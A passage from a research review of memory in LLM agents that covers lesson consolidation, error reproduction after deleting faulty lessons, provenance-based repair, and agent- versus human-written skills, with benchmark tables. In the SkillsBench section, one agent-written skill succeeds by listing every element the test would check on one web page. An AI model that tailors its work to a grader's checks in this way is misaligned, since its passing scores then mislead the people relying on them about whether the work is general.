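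Lessons overfit when they come from a narrow range of tasks. After a model repeatedly consolidated lessons from one family of puzzles, it still solved exact repeats but failed on simple variations. On ALFWorld, ACE stored an instruction to put a heated mug straight into the cabinet, although in other tasks of that type the destination is a countertop, a shelf or a fridge.

As these examples show, it is risky to trust a lesson just because the agent has kept it for a long time. In one of Zhang and colleagues' runs of ExpeL, which counts edits to a rule as votes for it, the top rule reached 99 votes. It began as specific advice on examining an object under a lamp. By the end it read "prioritize actions that directly advance the current subgoal", which any agent would do anyway. Most of its votes had been for earlier versions of the rule.

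IBM's *How Much Should an Agent Remember?* describes a deployed memory system that had a related problem without repeated rewriting. Many episodes had independently led to the lesson that an agent reading a long list should keep requesting pages until one contains fewer items than the page limit. The agent assumed a limit of 20, but the default was 5. It saw five items on the first page, concluded that it had reached the end and missed the rest. The number of episodes behind a lesson shows that a situation recurs, but the lesson can still be wrong.

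### Lessons against the episodes behind them

If consolidation loses information, an agent might do better by rereading its episodes. Zhang and colleagues therefore compared several systems with a simple log of the episodes those systems had learned from. The table shows percentage success rates on ALFWorld, averaged over four repeats.

| What the agent read | GPT-5.4-mini | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
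| No memory | 51.6 | 50.5 |
| All episodes | 91.1 | 81.9 |
| 16 of the episodes | 76.8 | 69.1 |
| ACE's lessons | 75.3 | 60.4 |
| Agent Workflow Memory's procedures | 69.1 | 46.4 |
| Dynamic Cheatsheet's notes | 57.1 | 48.2 |

Sixteen past episodes were at least as useful to the agent as the lessons ACE had distilled from the full set of episodes. This agrees with ExpeL's results on the same benchmark. ReasoningBank found the opposite on simulated websites, but its agent saw only one past episode at a time.

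On these benchmarks, a model had summarized each episode before the comparison, but it never merged episodes. The results are therefore stronger evidence against generalizing across episodes than against shortening them.

In one comparison on AppWorld, an agent using ACE's lessons scored 76 when ACE learned with the correct answers, compared with 73 using all episodes and 66 without memory. The margin over episodes is small, at three of 100 test tasks. When ACE learned without the answers, the score was 65. Distillation may be worthwhile when feedback is good, but an agent that has only a user's occasional corrections is closer to learning without the answers.

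Zhang and colleagues concede that an agent can't keep adding raw histories to its context forever, and they expect long-running agents to need both episodes and lessons. Their tests suggest that strong models can handle a lot of context before reaching a limit. Padding GPT-5.4's input with unrelated puzzles, from about 99,000 to 790,000 tokens, lowered its accuracy by 3.6 points. But the longer input costs more money at every step, and the history of an agent that works all year would exceed even that length.

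### Letting the agent decide what to keep

An agent might avoid the damage if it could choose when to consolidate. Zhang and colleagues compared two versions of ARC-AGI Stream. In one, the agent could keep an episode, delete it or consolidate several into a lesson. In the other, it had to consolidate at every step and couldn't keep any episodes.

When the agent could choose whether to consolidate episodes into lessons, it filled its space for episodes and wrote few lessons. In the main experiment, it was roughly twice as accurate as when it was forced to consolidate. The benefit came almost entirely from the episodes. When the agent could read only its lessons, it did no better than without memory, and when the researchers disabled consolidation, it did as well as when it could choose.

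The ten-run repeats give weaker support for letting agents decide when to consolidate. With one puzzle per update, agents that could decide ended at 49.0%, compared with 43.2% under forced consolidation. With eight puzzles per update they did worse, at 39.8% against 47.8%, and with 32 the two were close, at 55.4% and 59.0%. Both did best with the largest batches, probably because these made it easier for the model to group related puzzles. Keeping episodes and consolidating them in large batches seems to matter more than letting the agent decide when to consolidate.

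Zhang and colleagues also gave four models full control over their memory through OpenCode, a general-purpose programming agent. The models could inspect, revise and delete anything. The table shows the share of 50 puzzles they solved.

| Model | No memory | Best score along the way | After 400 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78% | 80% | 68% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40% | 58% | 48% |
| GLM 5.2 | 22% | 44% | 22% |
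| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28% | 40% | 18% |

All four peaked and then declined, but the middle column exaggerates the pattern. If a score fluctuates by chance, the best of several measurements will usually be higher than the last one even when nothing has changed. The same problem affects a survey by Zhang and colleagues, which reports how far seven memory systems fell from their peaks. Some of those falls were under one point and mean very little, but ACE's 50-point fall with GPT-5.4-mini on AppWorld is far too large to be due to chance.

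Comparing the last column with the first is fairer. GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek ended 10 points below where they started, GLM ended where it started, and Sonnet was still 8 points ahead. So hundreds of updates didn't always make memory harmful, but they left no benefit for three of the four models. GPT-5.5 was by far the best at the puzzles and had the least to gain from memory, yet it lost as much as DeepSeek.

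### Consolidation that has held up better

*How Much Should an Agent Remember?* argues that IBM's developers had to consolidate lessons. Otherwise, if five tasks each teach an agent to check for further pages, it stores five versions of the same lesson. A search that returns only the few closest matches then returns these copies, and the agent never sees different advice.

The first attempt was to ask a model for a small set of highly relevant rules. The model wrote twelve that read well, and they raised DeepSeek-V3.2's success rate on AppWorld by 2.9 points. The replacement method merges two lessons only if following one amounts to following the other, and it keeps any lesson the model overlooks unchanged. This reduced 290 lessons to 191, which raised the success rate by 9.5 points. Of the 191, 144 came from a single episode each, and summaries tend to drop lessons of that kind.

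A longer list didn't help every model. The weaker gpt-oss-120b reached 51.2% with all 199 of its lessons and 55.4% with about 29 that the program selected for each task. The system can select lessons this way because it keeps the rest in the store. But IBM consolidated the lessons only once, after the agent had finished its training tasks, so its results support careful merging but don't show what happens after hundreds of rounds.

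*Use and Disuse* (Zeng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents a more direct counterexample. Its agent, Hippocam, repeatedly consolidates its history, making older material steadily more abstract. But it keeps the original messages underneath each summary, so it can open a summary and recover the details. On series of medical diagnoses and software-tool choices, it answered 81.7% of the first 150 tasks in each series correctly, compared with 69.0% for the same model without memory. Its accuracy was still rising at task 300, clearly for the diagnoses and modestly for the tool choices.

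This is good evidence that repeated consolidation doesn't have to ruin an agent's memory. It is weaker evidence that the memory was still improving, because Zeng and colleagues plotted average accuracy over all tasks so far, which can keep rising after performance has peaked if recent tasks go better than early ones. The agent also saw the correct answer after every task, so it had a chance to correct bad lessons.

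*Don't Just Trust Your Memory* (Lee, Choi and colleagues, 2026) presents WikiTrace, a system that writes up to three lessons from each episode and never rewrites them. Each lesson links to an explanation of why the episode succeeded or failed, and to the full record. The agent can follow these links when a lesson is too vague, contradicts another or comes from a failure.

Across eight sets of tasks, the agent averaged 79.5 without memory, 87.0 with the lessons alone and 90.2 with the links as well. ExpeL, which revises its rules, averaged 80.3. But ReasoningBank, which also doesn't revise its lessons, averaged only 81.7, so avoiding revision isn't enough to make lessons good. The 3.2-point gain from the links is easier to interpret because the lessons were the same in both conditions. Like IBM, Lee and colleagues built the memory once from a fixed set of episodes, but a list of lessons that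 only grows would eventually accumulate the duplicates that IBM describes.

### What would show that consolidation is safe

A higher average score can hide losses, because an agent can gain on some tasks while losing the ability to do others, as it did on the 33 puzzles. Lee and colleagues therefore measure two rates. Gain is how often the agent succeeds with memory on tasks it usually fails without memory. Regression is how often it fails with memory on tasks it usually solves without memory.

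Agents are inconsistent, so a method's regression rate should be compared with the rate for reruns without memory. When Lee and colleagues reran their agent without memory, it failed on 9.7% of the tasks it had usually solved before. The rate was 6.5% with the lessons alone and 4.5% with WikiTrace's links added. A consolidation method would pass this part of the test if, after hundreds of updates, its regression rate was no higher than the rate for reruns.

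Consolidated lessons should also be at least as good as the episodes they replace. A fair test would give one agent the lessons and another a selection of the original episodes that takes up the same number of tokens. Both would attempt the same held-out tasks at fixed points in the stream, over several runs, and would be compared on their final results rather than their best. Consolidation would also be justified if lessons matched episodes in accuracy while using far fewer tokens.

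For corrections from users, the held-out tasks would also have to include the exceptions, such as the French client's US tax filing. Exceptions come up rarely, so researchers who test a random sample of tasks could easily miss that one had been lost. They would have to record each exception when the user states it and test it again after every round of consolidation.

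## Whether mistakes survive the removal of a faulty lesson

An agent may write a faulty lesson from the start or damage a good one by rewriting it repeatedly. Deleting the lesson may not remove the mistakes it caused, because by the time a user notices it, the agent may have acted on it many times and stored the results.

Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, distinguish two ways a mistake can persist. In error propagation, the agent retrieves a bad record and repeats the mistake in it. In error reproduction, a bad lesson shapes an episode, and the agent later writes the same lesson again from that episode. Deleting the lesson ends its direct reuse but leaves the episodes it shaped, from which the agent could write it again.

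### How a deleted lesson comes back

Suppose the agent in the euro example follows its note "always euros", writes reports in euros for three US clients, and stores them as successes. In April, the user deletes the note, but the three reports stay in the agent's memory. In May, the agent reviews its past episodes for patterns. Every report is in euros, whether the client is French or American, so the agent writes a new note, "reports use euros".

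The agent didn't draw directly on the old note when it wrote the new one. Deleting the old note may have made the problem worse, because the store now holds three successful reports in euros and no record that anyone objected. If the agent had kept the user's objection as a correction, it would have had a reason in May to doubt the pattern.

Other notes can survive too. If the agent had written "US clients accept euros" in March, the user would have to find and delete that note as well.

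Wang, Panaganti and Zhou break down the probability that the agent writes and stores a bad lesson in this way on any one occasion:

probability = q × α × η

Here q is the probability that the agent draws on at least one episode it produced while a bad lesson was in its context, α is the probability that the new lesson is then bad, and η is the probability that the agent then stores it. With invented values of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.5, the probability of storing a new bad lesson is 0.1. Deleting the original note doesn't change q for the episodes already in the store, although q should fall as the agent adds episodes it produced without the note. Excluding the affected episodes would reduce q to zero, and rejecting every bad lesson would reduce η to zero. The formula describes a single occasion and doesn't imply that errors multiply over time.

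### How closely agents follow what they retrieve

Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, studied how errors propagate in three agents that store episodes but never write lessons. One answers questions about hospital records by writing code, one plans a car's path, and one identifies attacks on a network. For each task, the program retrieves one to four similar past tasks, along with the agent's output for each. Most experiments used GPT-4o-mini, a small and now dated model.

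The more closely a new task resembled the retrieved ones, the more the agent's output resembled the old output. For the hospital agent, the researchers measured the similarity between outputs with a tool for detecting plagiarized code. They found the same relationship on the driving task with two stronger models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3. However, they plotted running averages, and both similarities could rise together as the store fills up. The plots therefore show that agents generally tend to follow past examples, but not how often an agent copies a particular one.

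A further test on the driving task shows how this tendency harms performance. Xiong and colleagues compared each agent with a version that retrieved the same examples but had every stored path replaced with the correct one, so any difference in performance had to come from errors in the stored paths. An agent that stored all its episodes fell behind the error-free version almost immediately, and the gap grew over time. An agent that stored only paths close to the correct one also started behind, but it caught up and was ahead after about 2,000 tasks. Small errors in memory evidently do little lasting harm if large ones are filtered out.

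The table gives success rates in percent. The agents in the first row kept their initial examples and stored nothing new.

| What the agent stored | Hospital records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | 16.9 | 40.5 | 60.3 |
| Every episode | 13.0 | 32.5 | 60.0 |
| Episodes that a model approved | 31.4 | 37.0 | 60.7 |
| The same, with deletion | 32.0 | 34.0 | 53.1 |
| Episodes that passed a check against the right answer | 38.9 | 50.9 | 63.3 |
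| The same, with deletion | 42.7 | 51.8 | 67.7 |

In the rows with deletion, the program removed a record if the agent had retrieved it several times and had done badly, on average, on those tasks. Deletion helped all three agents when the program had the right answers. When a model judged the results instead, deletion made two of the agents worse, and the network agent ended up well below where it had started.

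This kind of deletion can eventually remove copies of a bad record, because it evaluates each record by its own results. But each copy can mislead the agent several times before it is deleted.

### Keeping episodes and discarding the guidance

An agent could avoid storing bad lessons by writing lessons for one task at a time and then throwing them away. The method that Wang, Panaganti and Zhou propose, Anti-Persistence, works this way. It keeps episodes and their outcomes, and handles each new task in four steps:

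1. It finds up to ten similar past tasks and checks how it used its memory in each. There are four options: read old episodes as they are, extract patterns of action from successes, draw up a plan from successes, or write warnings based on failures.
2. It chooses the option with the highest score.
3. It retrieves up to five suitable episodes. Unless it has chosen to use them as they are, a model turns them into guidance for this task.
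4. The agent does the task. The program stores the episode, its outcome and the option it chose, and discards the guidance.

The score in the second step is:

score = average reward + 0.5 × √(ln N / n)

N is the number of similar tasks and n is the number of those in which the agent used the option. The reward is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, minus 0.05 if writing the guidance took an extra call to the model. The average gives more weight to similar and recent tasks. The second term favors options the agent has rarely tried.

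This is close to what advocates of case-based reasoning recommend, because the agent generalizes only once it knows the new task.

The researchers compared the method with agents that stored only episodes, only lessons, or both. They used three benchmarks and three open-weights models. In each of ten rounds, an agent learned from 50 training tasks and then attempted all the held-out tasks with its memory frozen. The table shows success rates in percent after the last round, averaged over three runs.

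| Model and benchmark | No memory | Episodes | Lessons | Both | Anti-Persistence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Scout, ALFWorld | 29.3 | 41.6 | 42.7 | 33.3 | 54.7 |
| Llama 4 Scout, WebShop | 33.3 | 45.3 | 37.3 | 35.3 | 46.3 |
| Llama 4 Scout, ScienceWorld | 9.4 | 20.0 | 18.9 | 7.2 | 30.6 |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, ALFWorld | 70.4 | 84.4 | 84.7 | 81.9 | 96.0 |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, WebShop | 36.0 | 50.7 | 38.3 | 47.0 | 54.0 |
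| Qwen3-Coder-Next, ScienceWorld | 27.2 | 43.8 | 34.0 | 36.3 | 52.6 |
| Gemma 4 31B, ALFWorld | 72.7 | 96.0 | 92.7 | 95.3 | 97.3 |
| Gemma 4 31B, WebShop | 43.3 | 48.0 | 45.3 | 51.3 | 53.3 |
| Gemma 4 31B, ScienceWorld | 44.2 | 51.7 | 46.7 | 56.3 | 54.1 |
| Average | 40.6 | 53.5 | 49.0 | 49.3 | 59.9 |

Anti-Persistence lost in two of the nine settings. Storing both episodes and lessons worked better for Gemma on ScienceWorld, although the difference is small compared with the variation between runs. On ALFWorld with Gemma, Reflexion scored 98.0%, just ahead of Anti-Persistence.

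The paper's title, *More Memory, Worse Agents*, overstates these results. Agents with stored lessons beat the agent without memory in all nine settings, and agents with both kinds of memory beat it in eight. Lessons usually helped less than other ways of using the same experience.

The source of the improvement also varies. With Llama 4 Scout on ALFWorld, stored episodes did no better than stored lessons, so Anti-Persistence's 12-point lead over lessons must come from how it uses the episodes. With Qwen3-Coder-Next on WebShop, an agent that just reread its episodes gained most of the improvement.

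Anti-Persistence might not fix the mistake in the euro example, because the agent would still have the three US reports in its store. It could retrieve them for the next US client and conclude again that reports use euros. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou acknowledge that errors can still return through stored episodes.

### Does reproduction explain the gains?

To test the effect of storage more directly, the researchers let the same system keep its guidance for later tasks. Its success rate fell in all four settings they tried. With Llama 4 Scout on ALFWorld, it dropped from 54.7% to 26.7%, slightly worse than with no memory. Qwen3-Coder-Next lost only 3.3 points on the same benchmark.

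This is good evidence that storing the guidance did harm, but it doesn't show how. The agent may have written the same errors again, reused old guidance that didn't fit the new task, or had less room in its context for useful episodes.

Another experiment suggests that reproduction isn't the whole explanation. On WebShop, GPT-5.5 screened new lessons before the agent could store them. Screening raised the lessons-only agent's success rate from 38.7% to 46.0%, so some of its lessons had probably been bad. But adding the screened lessons to Anti-Persistence as a fixed supplement lowered its success rate from 56.0% to 44.0%. These lessons had passed a check and never changed, so a growing stock of rewritten errors is unlikely to have caused the drop.

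The researchers also gave an agent deliberately wrong rules for 30 AppWorld tasks. Its success rate was 20.0%, compared with 23.0% without rules and 40.0% with correct rules on the same subjects. The difference between wrong rules and no rules is about one task. They did not check what lessons the agent would have drawn from these episodes, so the experiment covers only the first half of the loop, the effect of rules on performance.

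The only evidence about the full loop comes from records of which lessons were in the agent's context during each episode. The researchers flagged a lesson as harmful if the agent's success rate was at least 5 percentage points lower on tasks where it had retrieved the lesson than on other tasks. They then traced each lesson to the episodes it came from, and to the earlier lessons in the agent's context during those episodes. In most of six settings, lessons with a flagged ancestor were more likely to be flagged themselves, by up to 55 percentage points with Llama 4 Scout on ALFWorld.

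This is only an association. An agent may retrieve certain lessons mainly for hard tasks, and the lessons it then writes will also tend to concern hard tasks. Both generations would be flagged even if neither contained an error. The paper also gives no group sizes, and its totals were not checked against the detailed logs. Errors could plausibly pass from old lessons to new ones, but these experiments don't establish that this happens or how often.

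### Recording where each case came from

Researchers in case-based reasoning had already considered how to repair the consequences of a bad case. In *Case Provenance*, Leake and Whitehead (2007) argue that the field had wrongly assumed a program would get prompt feedback on every solution. They cite a help desk with an average response rate below 8%.

They give the example of a program that decides on $20,000 loans by copying its earlier decision for the applicant with the most similar income. It starts with two cases, a refusal at $40,000 and an approval at $125,000. If applicants earning $60,000, $80,000 and $100,000 then apply in that order, it refuses all three, because each time the closest stored case is a refusal. If they apply in the reverse order, it approves the applicants earning $100,000 and $80,000.

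Suppose the original refusal was a mistake and somebody deletes it. The three later refusals remain, and the program will use them to decide new applications. Finding them requires a record of which earlier case the program adapted to produce each one.

Leake and Whitehead tested the idea on house prices in Boston and the ages of abalone, a kind of shellfish. Their program held 100 cases. It solved each problem by adapting the closest case, stored its answer as a new case and dropped another at random. After each problem, a simulated expert corrected one randomly chosen case.

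With the best methods, the program's average error was 12% to 17% lower when it also recalculated related cases than when only the corrected case changed. Updating the cases derived from the corrected one helped more than updating the case it came from, because a case has one source but may have many cases derived from it.

Provenance also helped decide which case the expert should check. When the expert always corrected the case that was the most adaptations away from a known right answer, the error was 75% lower on the abalone data and 82% lower on the Boston data than with random checks. The benefit was so large partly because the program's simple adaptation method added error at every step. For an agent, the equivalent would be to ask the user about the lesson furthest removed from anything the user has confirmed.

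In *Using Case Provenance to Propagate Feedback to Cases and Adaptations*, Leake and Dial (2008) passed corrections in both directions without overwriting cases already known to be right. This lowered the error further on both data sets, though only slightly on the Boston data. Case bases that started with more errors benefited more.

A wrong answer can also come from the way a program adapts a case. Leake and Dial traced errors to adaptation rules, using 333 home listings and 272 automatically generated rules. When a price was wrong, the program divided the blame among the rules that had produced it. Removing the rules with the most blame improved accuracy more than removing random ones. Random removal often helped too, probably because many of the rules were poor.

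These programs predicted a single number and could recalculate it almost instantly. An agent might have to redo a whole task to repair one descendant, and it can't take back a report it has already sent.

### What an agent would have to log

An agent needs two kinds of link to trace how "always euros" came back. The first connects each lesson to the episodes it was drawn from, and Lee and colleagues' WikiTrace already records these links. The second connects each episode to the lessons and older episodes that were in the context when the agent produced it. Without the second kind, nobody can tell that the three US reports are in euros because of a deleted note. These links must remain after the note is deleted. The log should also show whether a user approved a result or merely said nothing.

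In *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026) built a repair system on a log of this kind. The log records what the agent read, concluded, planned and did, every change to its memory, and what each step relied on. Once someone identifies a faulty memory, the system traces what later depended on it. It keeps conclusions that have independent support, deactivates unsupported memories, and repeats only the steps needed for a correct answer.

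On 150 constructed cases, the system corrected the failed answer 85.3% of the time, compared with 77.3% for a method in which a model judged what to repair. But when the agent used the repaired memory again, failures recurred at a rate of 26.6%, compared with 12.1% for the other method. Wang, Yu and colleagues attribute the higher recurrence to the system repeating fewer steps. Another possible reason is that a lesson repeating the error in general terms could stay active, because the system deactivates a derived memory only if it contains a specific detail from the faulty one, such as a number or date, that appears in no sound memory.

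The same need arises when a user wants private information removed. *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind* (2026) proposes tracking and deleting messages derived from that information, since otherwise it can reappear after being deleted.

Logging everything in an agent's context is simple, but the agent reads many notes that don't affect what it does. *MemShift* (2026) therefore treats a record of what an agent read as only an approximation of what its result depended on. A system that uses such records to trace everything linked to a faulty lesson might discard or redo a lot of sound work.

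*When Does a Memory Descendant Need Repair?* (Chae, Luo and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a shorter log is enough. In each of 50 simulated series, an assistant received 24 facts about fictional entities (six of them wrong) and stored yes-or-no conclusions drawn from these facts. The program later corrected the wrong facts. The assistant answered 90.7% of related questions correctly when an outdated conclusion stayed in memory, and 99.6% once the conclusion was gone.

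The researchers then had a model link each conclusion only to the memories that materially supported it. In the longest chains of reasoning, these links reached about half of the conclusions that had drawn on a corrected fact. But across all chain lengths, they reached 95% to 100% of the conclusions that were now wrong. The same number of random links, with the same accuracy, reached only about two thirds of them.

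Half the links can be enough because a conclusion may have more support than it needs. Suppose the agent uses euros for any client that has its head office in France or keeps its accounts in euros, and one client meets both conditions. The agent can record only the accounts as its reason. If the head office turns out to be in Geneva, the conclusion still holds, and the agent doesn't need to revisit it.

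This result is encouraging, but it relies on fixed rules that determine every conclusion. No such rule determines the lesson an agent draws from three reports. If one of the reports turns out to be wrong, the lesson becomes less certain, and someone has to judge whether it is still justified.

### Telling reproduction from a repeated mistake

If "always euros" returns after the user deletes it, the model might have written it again from the French client's report alone, as it did the first time. In that case, removing the old US reports wouldn't prevent the lesson from returning.

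Models often repeat mistakes without a lesson to prompt them. In *Don't Forget What You Just Learned* (2026), an agent without stored lessons sometimes corrected a mistake by trying a task again. *Don't Forget What You Just Learned* reports that only 52.4% of these repairs lasted through the next encounter with the task, and 42.9% through the one after that. With stored lessons, the figures were 76.9% and 67.3%. Any study of reproduction has to subtract a background rate of this kind:

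reproduction = P(lesson returns after episodes produced with it) − P(lesson returns after episodes produced without it)

Both groups of agents would use the same model and do the same tasks. The researchers would delete the lesson from the first group's store, then have both groups write new lessons from their episodes. If the lesson appeared in 60% of the first group's runs and 45% of the second's, reproduction would account for the difference of 15 percentage points. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou's records don't allow this comparison because the agents used different lessons on different tasks.

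*Lessons from Luck* (2026) studies a related question with a design that would also suit this one. A scripted decision of known quality gets a good or bad outcome at random, and a model writes a lesson from it. Later sessions of the same model receive the same evidence and differ only in the memory they are given, so a systematic difference in their decisions must come from that memory. To test whether a faulty lesson comes back after it is removed, researchers could let those sessions produce episodes, delete the lesson and check what the model writes next.

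They could also plant a lesson that the model would almost never invent, such as listing clients in reverse alphabetical order. If that lesson reappeared, the model would almost certainly have picked it up from the episodes. But the model may spot such an odd habit in old episodes more easily than it would a realistic mistake, so the test could overstate how often ordinary errors return.

The researchers would also need a way to decide whether a new lesson contains the old error. *Beyond Self-Reflection* (2026) offers a test: the task's rules or feedback must show that an action was wrong, and the stored lesson must recommend or justify that action. In its example, an agent tries to pay for a reservation change with travel certificates, which the rules forbid. After the rejection, the agent attributes the failure to the order of its steps and stores advice to reorder them and retry. This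 advice still involves the forbidden payment, even though the wording is new. A note that only records the failed attempt wouldn't count as containing the error.

With such a test, researchers could compare deleting only the lesson, deleting the lesson and everything derived from it, and deleting all of that plus the episodes the lesson shaped. This would show how much an agent has to delete before a mistake stops coming back, and how much useful experience it loses.

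## Whether agents write rules as useful as people's

Models wrote nearly all the faulty lessons in these experiments, so it's unclear whether the problem is storing rules or letting agents write them. If an agent does better with rules written by people but not with rules written by agents, the problem is how agents write them. People could then write the rules, as pathologists do for ripple-down systems, or developers could train models to write better ones, as SkillOS does. If people's rules didn't help either, the case for keeping episodes would be stronger.

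In an early comparison, the ExpeL experiments, GPT-4's rules beat the ones the researchers wrote by hand. People's rules did better in most later comparisons, but those people usually knew things that the agents didn't.

### Skills written in advance

*SkillsBench* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 87 professional tasks, such as analyzing financial filings or scheduling a factory. Each task comes with "curated" skills, which are folders of instructions and sometimes scripts that people prepared for that kind of work. The table shows success rates in percent with no skills, with skills that an agent wrote, and with the curated skills.

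| Agent and model | No skills | Agent-written | Curated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Opus 4.7 | 43.0 | 34.9 | 61.2 |
| Codex, GPT-5.5 | 46.8 | 35.5 | 66.5 |
| Gemini CLI, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.0 | 24.5 | 60.8 |

Agent-written skills lowered success by 8.1 to 11.5 percentage points, while curated skills raised it by 18.2 to 24.8. In an earlier version of the paper, which used older models and a simpler procedure, agent-written skills lowered success by an average of 1.3 points.

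In the current version, one session writes the skills and a second, fresh session uses them. The first session can read the task and inspect its files, but it must write reusable skills without solving the task. It never finds out whether the skills work. The experiment therefore tests what a model can write from prior knowledge, not what it can learn from corrections.

Li and colleagues also examined a few runs in which the three conditions gave very different results. In 10 of 12 such runs with Codex and Gemini CLI, the agent never opened or mentioned the skills. If this was also common in the other runs, badly written skills can't explain most of the drop for these two agents. Missing runs may explain a little of it. Eight of Gemini's 261 runs were missing, which would account for about 3 points of its 11.5-point drop if they were counted as failures.

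Claude Code sometimes wrote skills instead of doing the task. In one run, the first session produced a correct 3D file while working out its advice, but left the file in a temporary folder because the session wasn't supposed to solve the task. It used up the run before the second session had made anything.

Some skills were wrong. One stated firmly that a 3D scan was in millimeters and included a script to convert the units, which made the object's calculated mass wrong by a factor of about a thousand. The curated skill warned against this conversion. But ten days after these runs, the benchmark's maintainers changed the test to also accept the millimeter reading, so the task had been ambiguous.

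The agent-written skill that most clearly succeeded was overfitted to one web page. It listed the exact components to fix and every element that the test would check. It worked because the second session involved the same page, and it would have been little use on another.

Liu, Ji and colleagues (2026) object in *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild* that the curated skills had a different advantage, because people tailored them to the test tasks. For example, the three curated skills for a task about finding days of flooding name the data service to use, give the web address of the flood thresholds and include code for counting the days. Li and colleagues forbid skills that contain a task's answers and check for this, but a person who knows the task can still choose which general procedure to explain. Models may also have helped to draft some of the skills, because the benchmark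 requires people to write the task instructions but requires only that skills be accurate and general.

### When an agent's own skills help

In *SkillLearnBench*, Zhong, Lu and colleagues (2026) found that agent-written skills can help. The benchmark has 100 variants of 20 tasks. Models wrote skills for each task from a single variant, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 then used those skills on all the variants. Its success rate was 10.2% without skills, 27% to 31% with agent-written skills, depending on the method, and 74.5% with human-written skills.

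The researchers had adjusted the tasks until the agent usually failed without a skill and had succeeded at least once with the human-written one. This selection makes the gap between those two conditions larger than it would be on ordinary tasks. It doesn't affect the finding that the agent did about as well on the held-out variants as on the variant the skill was drawn from. The skills, though incomplete, weren't overfitted to that variant.

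A model also graded the text of the skills. Human-written skills contained 93% of the key points for a task, and agent-written ones only 37% to 41%. The gap was much smaller on a score for completeness, precision and consistency, where human-written skills got 53 out of 100 and agent-written ones 44 to 48. The list of key points came partly from the human-written skills, which favors those skills. Even so, the agents seem to have lacked knowledge more than the ability to write clear instructions.

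In *MUSE-Autoskill* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026), an agent called MUSE first attempted 75 SkillsBench tasks without skills. When it had a usable successful attempt at a task, it turned that attempt into a skill, then tried the task five more times with the skill. This produced skills for 47 tasks, and the researchers scored the other 28 as zero. The scores for those 28 tasks in the table below follow from the published averages.

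| Tasks | No skills | MUSE's own skills | Human-written skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| 47 tasks with a skill from MUSE | 74.9 | 85.2 | 81.2 |
| The other 28 | about 0 | 0 (no skill) | about 24 |
| All 75 | 47.0 | 53.4 | 59.7 |

Human-written skills lead overall only because of tasks that MUSE couldn't do by itself. On tasks it could do, its own skills were at least as good. Codex and Claude Code, running on the same model, show a similar pattern. On tasks where they had scored almost nothing, they scored about 25% with human-written skills. On the remaining tasks, their own skills were only one or two points behind the human-written ones.

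Each skill was tested on the task it came from, much like the retries in Reflexion, so these tests aren't evidence of transfer. Some skills didn't work even on those tasks. On a heating-control task, MUSE's success rate fell from 80% to 20% when it used its own skill, which preserved a tuning procedure suited to the measurement noise in one run.

Lin and colleagues also used SkillLearnBench, where MUSE scored 43% without skills, 48% with skills it wrote itself and 72% with skills written by people. Codex gained one point from its own skills and Claude Code gained four. These gains are much smaller than those Zhong and colleagues measured. Lin and colleagues' agents used GPT-5.5, which did far better without skills than Sonnet 4.6 had, and much of the information in its skills may not have been new to the model.

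### Whether feedback makes the difference

The contrast between SkillsBench and MUSE suggests that an agent should try a task before writing about it. MUSE had a procedure that had already worked, while the agents in SkillsBench were guessing. SkillLearnBench complicates this explanation, because skills written in one pass without feedback still raised success from 10% to 30%. Even untested advice could do little harm there, since the agents failed about 90% of the time without it.

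Zhong and colleagues compared this one-pass method with two that revise the skills. In the first, the agent tries the task, reviews its attempt and revises the skill once. In the second, the agent can question a "teacher" after each failure. The teacher is a model that is given the human-written skill and offers hints without revealing the text. Its role is the closest in these studies to that of a user who corrects an agent.

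The one-pass method averaged 30.4% across six models, self-review 31.1% and the teacher 27.5%. Skills produced with the teacher's help contained slightly more of the key points than one-pass skills did, but the agent used only 60% of them, compared with 71% for the one-pass method.

In a longer test of four rounds, however, accuracy rose steadily with a teacher, while with self-review it rose briefly and then fell sharply. Zhong and colleagues conclude that outside feedback leads to real improvement and self-review to drift. This is plausible, since a model that only rereads its own work gets no new facts, but the test covered only three office tasks and one model. In the main experiment, the six models averaged 53.5% on the same three tasks with self-review and 30.9% with a teacher.

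More examples didn't help either. On those office tasks, one-pass skills scored 56.7% when based on a single variant and 27.8% when based on five. The researchers suspect that the model wrote vaguer instructions to cover all the variants, which resembles the loss of detail in repeated consolidation.

Agents may do better at revising guidance that already exists. Liu and colleagues collected about 34,000 skills from public code repositories and let Claude Opus 4.6 search them while working on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks. It succeeded on 57.7% without skills and on 61.4% with the skills it found. In a third condition it did the following before its real attempt:

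1. It read the task and all the skills it had found.
2. It tried to solve the task and judged its own result, without access to the benchmark's tests.
3. It noted which skills had helped and which had misled it.
4. It combined the useful parts into new skills for this task.

Fresh attempts using these rewritten skills succeeded 65.5% of the time, compared with 63.3% when Opus improved each skill without knowing the task.

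Part of the gain may come from the practice attempt, which the agent without skills didn't get. But on SkillsBench, practice wasn't enough to raise Opus's success rate when the researchers removed the curated skills from the collection. The rate was 38.4% before rewriting and 37.9% after. With the curated skills included, rewriting raised Opus's rate from 40.1% to 48.2% but lowered that of another model, Kimi K2.5, from 33.5% to 26.7%, perhaps because Kimi misjudged which skills were useful.

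Liu and colleagues say rewriting multiplies the quality already in the skills but doesn't add new knowledge. That fits the results from MUSE, whose own skills couldn't help with tasks it had never solved. It also gives some support to advocates of case-based reasoning, because the agent did best when it adapted old material after seeing the new task. People didn't revise the same skills in any of these comparisons, so we can't tell whether they would have done it better.

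### One skill for a whole kind of work

General rules that an agent writes in advance may contradict the task it is later given. In *Do LLM-Generated Skills Make Better AI Data Scientists?*, Huang (2026) had Gemini 2.5 Pro write one skill for each of four kinds of work: cleaning data, writing database queries, running statistical tests and producing reports. Nine model configurations then attempted 56 tasks with the whole skill, with parts of it or with no skill.

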